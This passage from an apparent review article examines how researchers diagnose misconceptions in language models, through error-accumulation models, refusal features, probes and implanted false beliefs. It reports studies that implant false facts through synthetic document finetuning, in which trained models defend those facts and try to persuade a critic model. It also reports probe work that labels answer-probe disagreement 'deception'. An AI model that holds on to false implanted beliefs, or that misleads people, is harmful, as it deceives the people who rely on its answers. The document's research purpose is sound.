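If the dependence on format is real, whether the error is a misconception depends on how stable a misconception has to be. Someone who requires the same wrong answer in every context would say that the model can compare the numbers but sometimes fails to. On diSessa's view, different situations trigger different ideas, so the description of the rule could include the format. That description would be as definite as one of BUGGY's bugs if it predicted errors on new pairs, but the whole-number version doesn't predict them. In either case, an evaluator who tested only one format would record an error rate of 0% or 100% and miss the dependence.

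### Small errors that add up

Some failures that look like the result of a wrong method may come from following a sound method slightly inexactly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that this can happen on long, repetitive tasks. At each step the model should attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors build up along the text until they are large enough to change a token of the answer.

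They assume that the accumulated error has $q$ independent components, each following a normal distribution whose spread grows in proportion to the task's length $c$. The model goes wrong when the total error exceeds a threshold. The accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right), \qquad \gamma(x,y) = \int_0^y t^{x-1}e^{-t}\,dt,$$

where $\Gamma(x)$ is the same integral taken to infinity. The noise rate $r$ sets how quickly errors build up, and $q$ is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Both are fitted separately for each model and prompt.

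With $q = 2$ the formula simplifies to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table uses this version with an invented noise rate of $r = 0.0001$. For comparison, the last column uses a fixed, independent chance of error at each step, chosen to match the formula at length 100.

| Length of task | Accuracy if errors accumulate | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
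| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accuracy stays near 100% as problems get longer and then collapses, although the model uses the same method at every length. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the model has a method for short problems but not for long ones.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list, solving the Tower of Hanoi, multiplying by 7,869, adding binary numbers, and adding decimal numbers with and without a prescribed method. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Shojaee and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that reasoning collapses on long versions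 of this puzzle. Raju and Netrapalli gave the models an explicit procedure in the prompt, so they didn't have to work out the moves, but accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve.

The formula fitted well in nearly every case, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow one prescribed method, the formula fitted. This supports their explanation, though they did not identify the methods the model had been using.

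A good fit is only indirect evidence about the mechanism. A formula with two adjustable numbers can match many falling curves, and the researchers looked at final accuracy, not at the models' activations. They found that a version with uncorrelated errors, where the spread grows with the square root of the length, fits about as well. They preferred the other version because its values of $q$ are easier to interpret.

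A further experiment suggests that attention does matter. When prompted to rewrite each number as a polynomial before multiplying, so that every digit carried a label for its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels may have helped Flash attend to the right digits, but the new prompt also spelled out the steps of the multiplication.

Repeating a question may not distinguish accumulated errors from a faulty rule. In this theory the error depends on the input, so a model could give the same wrong answer to a long sum every time. Comparing different questions of the same length is more useful, because the formula predicts one average accuracy for all three-digit sums, whereas the procedure in the one-layer network predicts that 445 + 555 will fail and 445 + 554 will succeed.

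### A familiar name and the default refusal

Answering a factual question involves no procedure like carrying, but researchers have traced part of what determines whether a model answers one. The Anthropic researchers who studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku also asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name and declined to answer. The researchers then examined its features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to identifiable things such as a name or a type of request.

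A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default whenever a user addressed the model as an assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthened these features. Names the model recognised, such as Michael Jordan, activated "known answer" features that suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named a seemingly random sport.

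This mechanism can go wrong when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to name a paper. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention.

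*Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar results from a different analysis, which found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent details about names it didn't know.

The mechanism predicts that a model asked for an obscure fact about a familiar name will guess when it should decline. It doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give, so it is less specific than a faulty rule. It is also incomplete. The Anthropic researchers had to push the features well beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

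### When a probe disagrees with the answer

If a model's activations contain information about what it knows, a probe may be right when the model's answer is wrong. Some researchers have described this as lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cognitive Dissonance* that this description is usually wrong, and sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe each were.

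| Kind of disagreement | Model's answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model confabulation | Confident and wrong | Unsure |
| "Deception" | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | Unsure | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity (the reverse case) | Confident and right | Unsure |

They put "deception" in quotation marks because they did not claim that the models intended to mislead. They tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of two-choice questions. Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%. A weighted combination of the two reached 90.5%, so each captured some information that the other missed.

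"Deception" was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements, where GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 71.0% for the probe. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed this result. The comparison also favours the probe because it learned from many labelled examples, while the model was given none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on the third set.

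When the model and the probe are both confident and wrong, the scheme counts them as agreeing and has no separate category for their shared error. A misconception that leaves no sign of doubt in the activations would be counted this way.

### False associations that resemble knowledge

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for errors of this kind. In their example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", drawing on what it has learned about Obama's strong links to the city. If it outputs Portland as an obscure person's birthplace, it is probably guessing.

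To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's output changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if the output changed more than it did for the average right answer, and an unassociated error otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Detectors distinguished unassociated errors from right answers well, with ranking scores of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the scores were only 0.48 to 0.69, the lowest no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

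Part of the difference follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if it depended on the name at least as much as a typical right answer does, so these errors were bound to resemble right answers in that respect. But associated errors also resembled right answers in ways the sorting didn't use. For example, disturbing the model's representation of the name, or of the last word before the answer, had similarly large effects on both.

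The low scores seem to conflict with *Too Consistent to Detect*, in which probes detected self-consistent errors fairly well. But an error can be self-consistent without being associated. For example, a default guess would repeat in every sample, yet a probe could still detect that the model isn't recalling anything.

Associated errors were most common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the people and things with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, and 1% of its answers about those with the least-viewed pages. They were also harder to prevent through training than unassociated errors. After Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions on which it would make an unassociated error, it declined 82% of such questions. After the same training for associated errors, it declined only 33%.

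## Misconceptions trained into models and the tests for belief

An evaluator usually can't confirm a suspected misconception, because nobody knows exactly what the model learned in training. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a known mistake into a model and checking whether a test finds it. They still have to ask whether the model believes the mistake or has only learned to say it.

### Teaching models to get algebra wrong

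In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to make pupils' mistakes in algebra. They wrote a program that generates 16 types of linear equation and solves each one either correctly or with one of 20 faulty rules, showing every step. One rule multiplies only the second term in a bracket, so a pupil using it turns 3(2x + 4) = 30 into 2x + 12 = 30 and gets x = 9 instead of 3.

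A "student" model learns one faulty rule to stand in for a single pupil, while a "tutor" model learns ten to reproduce the mistakes of many pupils. Both started as Llama, Phi or Qwen models with four to eight billion parameters, which had already learned to solve at least 90% of the problems correctly. Three measures of the training's effect are shown here for the bracket rule.

| Measure | Example | Answer that counts |
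|---|---|---|
| Misconception accuracy | 3(2x + 4) = 30 | 9 |
| Correct accuracy where the rule applies | 3(2x + 4) = 30 | 3 |
| Correct accuracy elsewhere | 5x + 2 = 22 | 4 |

A student passes if it reaches 90% misconception accuracy and answers at least 90% of other problems correctly. A tutor must reach 90% misconception accuracy on all ten rules and solve 90% of all problems correctly when asked to.

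When student models trained only on a faulty rule, their misconception accuracy rose but they got worse at solving problems correctly. They got worse even on problems where the rule doesn't apply, though more slowly. Adding correct examples fixed this for most rules. One correct example for every four faulty ones could be enough, and misconception accuracy stayed at 90–95%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the students had overapplied the faulty rule. But the bracket rule can't apply to an equation without brackets, so the students must have made some other mistake there, or a distorted version of this one. They may have lost some of their skill, as models often do after narrow training. Liu and colleagues counted the wrong answers on these problems but didn't sort them by type of mistake, so they can't tell whether the students overapplied the rule or got worse in general.

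The tutors, by contrast, learned to reproduce the mistakes from 100 to 800 examples of each rule, while their accuracy on correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. They needed plenty of data, since with 80 examples of each, they reached 90% on only one of the ten rules.

Both kinds of model also needed training examples that showed the working. When the examples gave only the wrong final answer, misconception accuracy stayed below 30%, and for the bracket rule it was below 1%. Liu and colleagues infer that a model can't learn a faulty rule without examples that show where the error enters the solution. But models this small may be unable to solve such equations in a single step by any rule, right or wrong. A comparison group trained only on correct final answers would have helped to settle this, but the paper reports none.

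### Holding a mistake or performing it

A pupil who believes the mistaken bracket rule answers 9 when asked to solve 3(2x + 4) = 30. An actor playing that pupil answers 9 in character and 3 out of character. Both would meet the definition of a student model, which requires the mistake on bracket problems and correct answers elsewhere, but doesn't specify the response when someone asks for the correct answer to a bracket problem.

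The tutors are clearly only acting as if they believe their rules. Four of the ten rules apply to every type of problem, and each of those four gives a different answer to 3x = 12.

| Rule | Answer to 3x = 12 |
|---|---|
| Divide by 3 (correct) | 4 |
| Add instead of dividing | 15 |
| Divide on one side only | 12 |
| Subtract instead of dividing | −9 |
| Divide the wrong way round | 1/4 |

A model can produce all five answers reliably only if something in the prompt indicates which one to give. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutors stayed accurate because seeing many kinds of error helps a model distinguish right from wrong reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on ten incompatible rules has to learn to follow whatever in the prompt identifies the rule, whereas a student with one rule can make the same mistake every time.

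Correct accuracy on problems where the faulty rule applies helps show whether a student model believes the rule. This accuracy fell when the models were trained on the faulty rule alone, so they weren't just making the mistake on request. Liu and colleagues recommend mixed training, but they don't report this measure for it. They report only misconception accuracy and correct accuracy on problems where the rule doesn't apply, so a model trained that way might believe the rule or just imitate someone who does.

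### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model believes what researchers put into it. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four groups, from plausible to absurd.

| Group | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
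| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They then tried three ways to implant the fact. The simplest was a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. A language model wrote 20 persuasive versions, and the researchers kept the most effective one. Another method, AlphaEdit, directly changes the model's parameters to replace one association with another, such as changing the temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

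The last method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers that treat the fact as true. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The false belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and egregious falsehoods required more documents than plausible ones.

### Three tests of how deep a belief goes

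A model that believes a fact should use it as well as repeat it, so Slocum and colleagues set tasks in which the fact matters only indirectly. To test the false fact about cake temperature, they asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the false facts in these tasks, except for some of the egregious ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The document-trained models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all their documents were in English.

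These scores leave out ambiguous responses, so they can hide differences in confidence. Suppose 54 of 100 responses fit the false fact, 6 fit the true one and 40 are ambiguous. The score is 54 out of 60, or 90%, the same as for a model that never hedges and gives the false answer 90 times out of 100.

The robustness tests separated the methods better. The researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text containing the false claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade Claude that the claim was true.

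Longer reasoning made little difference either. A document-trained version of Qwen3-32B was instructed to look for contradictions and reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between the false claim and the true one partway through at most 10% of the time. In one case its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. Slocum and colleagues point out that developers may not have trained current models to question their beliefs while reasoning.

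Egregious falsehoods were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An evaluator who gave only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

For the internal test, the researchers trained probes to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted facts. A fact passed only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Most facts passed, whether they were implanted by document training or by prompting. If prompted models don't really believe the facts, as their behaviour under pressure suggests, this kind of probe can't distinguish believing a fact from acting as if it were true.

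Slocum and colleagues trained a stricter probe on examples that included implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the probe's data. They tested the probe on each of the 60 facts after training it on the other 59. It recognised most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

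Neither result is easy to interpret. The probe may have detected the style of the documents, which used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. In that case, detecting a falsehood wouldn't show that the model disbelieved it. The falsehoods that escaped detection were also the most plausible. Even before this training, the model tended to agree with the false claims about events after the cutoff, so the training had little to change there.

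### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also tested training that signals that a fact is false. In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on the others. The models learned from the documents even though they could identify them as false when asked.

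The result was very different when the researchers trained the model on conversations that began with a system prompt saying that the facts were false but that the model must act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the false belief was gone. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role, but not its ordinary answers.

If the training prompts for the algebra-student models ask for a pupil's mistaken answer, the models may apply the faulty rule only when asked for one. If the prompts present the wrong solution as the solution, the models are more likely to apply the rule whenever they are asked to solve an equation. Retesting the models by asking plainly for the right answer, and then challenging them to check their work, would show which had happened.

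Behavioural tests can also fail to distinguish pretending from belief. When Slocum and colleagues told models to pretend, without giving them any training, the models did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions and failed only when told to scrutinise their answers. A model that kept pretending under scrutiny would pass that test too.

### Belief as consistent assertion

These tests depend on a view of what a belief is. On the simplest view, only what a model says matters. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. The behavioural part of his criterion for a belief that P is that the model "consistently outputs P", or text with similar content, when directly asked about it. He calls the state "belief*" because it requires no conscious experience.

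False beliefs can meet this criterion. Ward and colleagues tested models on sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model that accepts the first two is coherent if it also accepts the third, whether or not the statements are true. The leap-year rule-follower would get full marks for accepting that every year divisible by four is a leap year, that 1900 is divisible by four, and that 1900 was a leap year.

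Ward and colleagues found that models could be fairly accurate and coherent on these questions, with no clear trend across model families. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers give a narrow view of belief. A model that is pretending can also assert a falsehood consistently, so the criterion doesn't distinguish it from a model that believes the falsehood.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

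In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. They look for an internal representation that marks statements as true or false, and set four requirements for it, each a matter of degree.

- **Accuracy:** on questions where the model should know the truth, the representation mostly marks true statements as true.
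- **Coherence:** it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true, and rewording a statement doesn't change the mark.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its answers.

Researchers can steer a model to test whether it uses a representation. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes it recommend a newspaper instead, the representation probably functions in part as a belief.

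No single requirement is enough to establish belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined some probes that identified true statements with high accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned to detect something that matched truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

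Requiring a probe to be accurate makes misconceptions harder to find, because it rewards the probe for matching the truth even where the model believes something false. Suppose a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 settled facts. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would be right about 950 of the facts. A probe that detected which statements most scientists accept might be right about all 1,000, and an evaluator who judged by accuracy alone would then choose it over the probe that read the model's beliefs.

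Herrmann and Levinstein reply that accuracy is only a starting point. They compare the problem to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter begins with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about them. Once the interpreter understands the language, they may find that the speaker is wrong about many other things. Similarly, a researcher would use facts that the model almost certainly has right to find the representation, then use that representation to look for false beliefs elsewhere.

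That works only if the representation is uniform, meaning that it represents the same thing in the new area. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ even between closely related kinds of statement. The standard probes that Slocum and colleagues trained on general knowledge also depend on uniformity.

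Herrmann and Levinstein also considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training, instead of whether they are true. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and doesn't explain a model's success as well. But they allow that a reasonableness test might suit models trained on synthetic data, which could form very inaccurate beliefs. The cake model, for example, was trained on 40,000 documents recommending 450°F, so it is arguably reasonable for it to believe them.

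### Belief as answerable to truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) hold in *Are Language Models Rational?* that an internal state is a belief only if being false makes it defective. A person who believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if they aren't, but a person who only imagines it is not.

This leads to an argument that some models have no beliefs at all. A model that has only learned to predict text needs internal states that predict text well. It might build an accurate picture of the world because that helps, but a false picture that predicted the text equally well would be just as useful. By this standard, GPT-3 is working correctly when it repeats the superstition about broken mirrors, and it has no misconception because it has no beliefs.

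Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to every language model. Developers usually train models further on human ratings, and if the raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the internal states are for. Those states can then be beliefs, including false ones.

By this standard, the algebra students may have no misconception even if they always give the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues trained them to answer 9, so a student that answers 9 is doing what its latest training selected for. But developers had already tuned the underlying models to follow instructions, perhaps partly to be truthful, and it is unclear which stage of training should set the standard.

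Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's broader sceptical argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans came to track the truth about many things because it helped them do that.

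The reply works better against Shanahan than against Hofweber and colleagues, who already grant that a model might represent the world in order to predict text. But the comparison with evolution is a problem for them too, because if the process that shaped a state determines what counts as an error in it, human beliefs should be judged by reproductive success rather than truth. Training on human ratings also provides an imperfect standard of truth, because raters reward what they think is true or what they like to hear.

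### A treaty with the wrong date

Suppose a model always says that the Treaty of Utrecht was signed in 1715. When asked for its reasoning, it writes that Queen Anne's government negotiated the treaty and that Anne died in 1714, and it correctly changes the date to 1713. The table shows how each criterion would treat the error.

| Criterion | Does the model believe 1715? | What the verdict depends on |
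|---|---|---|
| Consistent assertion | Yes, if only plain questions count | Whether a request for reasoning is a direct question |
| Depth of belief (Slocum and colleagues) | At most shallowly | Whether related answers also use 1715 |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements | Behaviour can't settle it | What the model represents as true before it reasons |
| Answerable to truth | Possibly | Whether training gave its states truth as a standard |
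| Broad scepticism about belief | No | Nothing in the model's answers |

An evaluator who asked only the plain question would find a perfectly consistent false belief, and after six attempts of the kind used in HACK would record that the model doesn't know the date. The tests of depth would also check what the model infers from the date. The Treaty of Paris was signed in 1763, so a model that believes the date is 1715 should say that the two treaties were 48 years apart, while one that knows the right date should say 50. Even if this model said 48, its belief would fail the test of robustness, because the model gives it up as soon as it reasons. The document-trained Qwen model seldom gave up its false beliefs when it reasoned.

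Herrmann and Levinstein's approach allows two explanations. The model may represent 1713 as correct all along, in which case its plain answer doesn't express its belief. Or it may represent 1715 as correct until it writes down the date of Anne's death, in which case it has a false belief and revises it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model's beliefs can change within a conversation, so the correction doesn't rule out an earlier misconception. To choose between the explanations, a researcher would read the model's representation of truth before any reasoning appears, then alter it to see whether the plain answer changes.

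Hofweber and colleagues care less about the correction than about the kind of state behind the first answer. If the model has only learned to predict text, and most of that text gives 1715, the answer is a good prediction and not a false belief. If later training made truth the standard, the same answer can be a mistaken belief, even a brief one. A sceptic like Shanahan would deny that the model has any belief to classify, but could still predict that it will answer 1715 to the next plain question.

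Confidence could be recorded separately. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a model's belief from its next-token probabilities. If the model gave 1715 a probability of 95% when asked plainly and 5% after reasoning, this measure would show a strong belief that nearly disappeared within one conversation. The consistent-assertion criterion doesn't use these probabilities.
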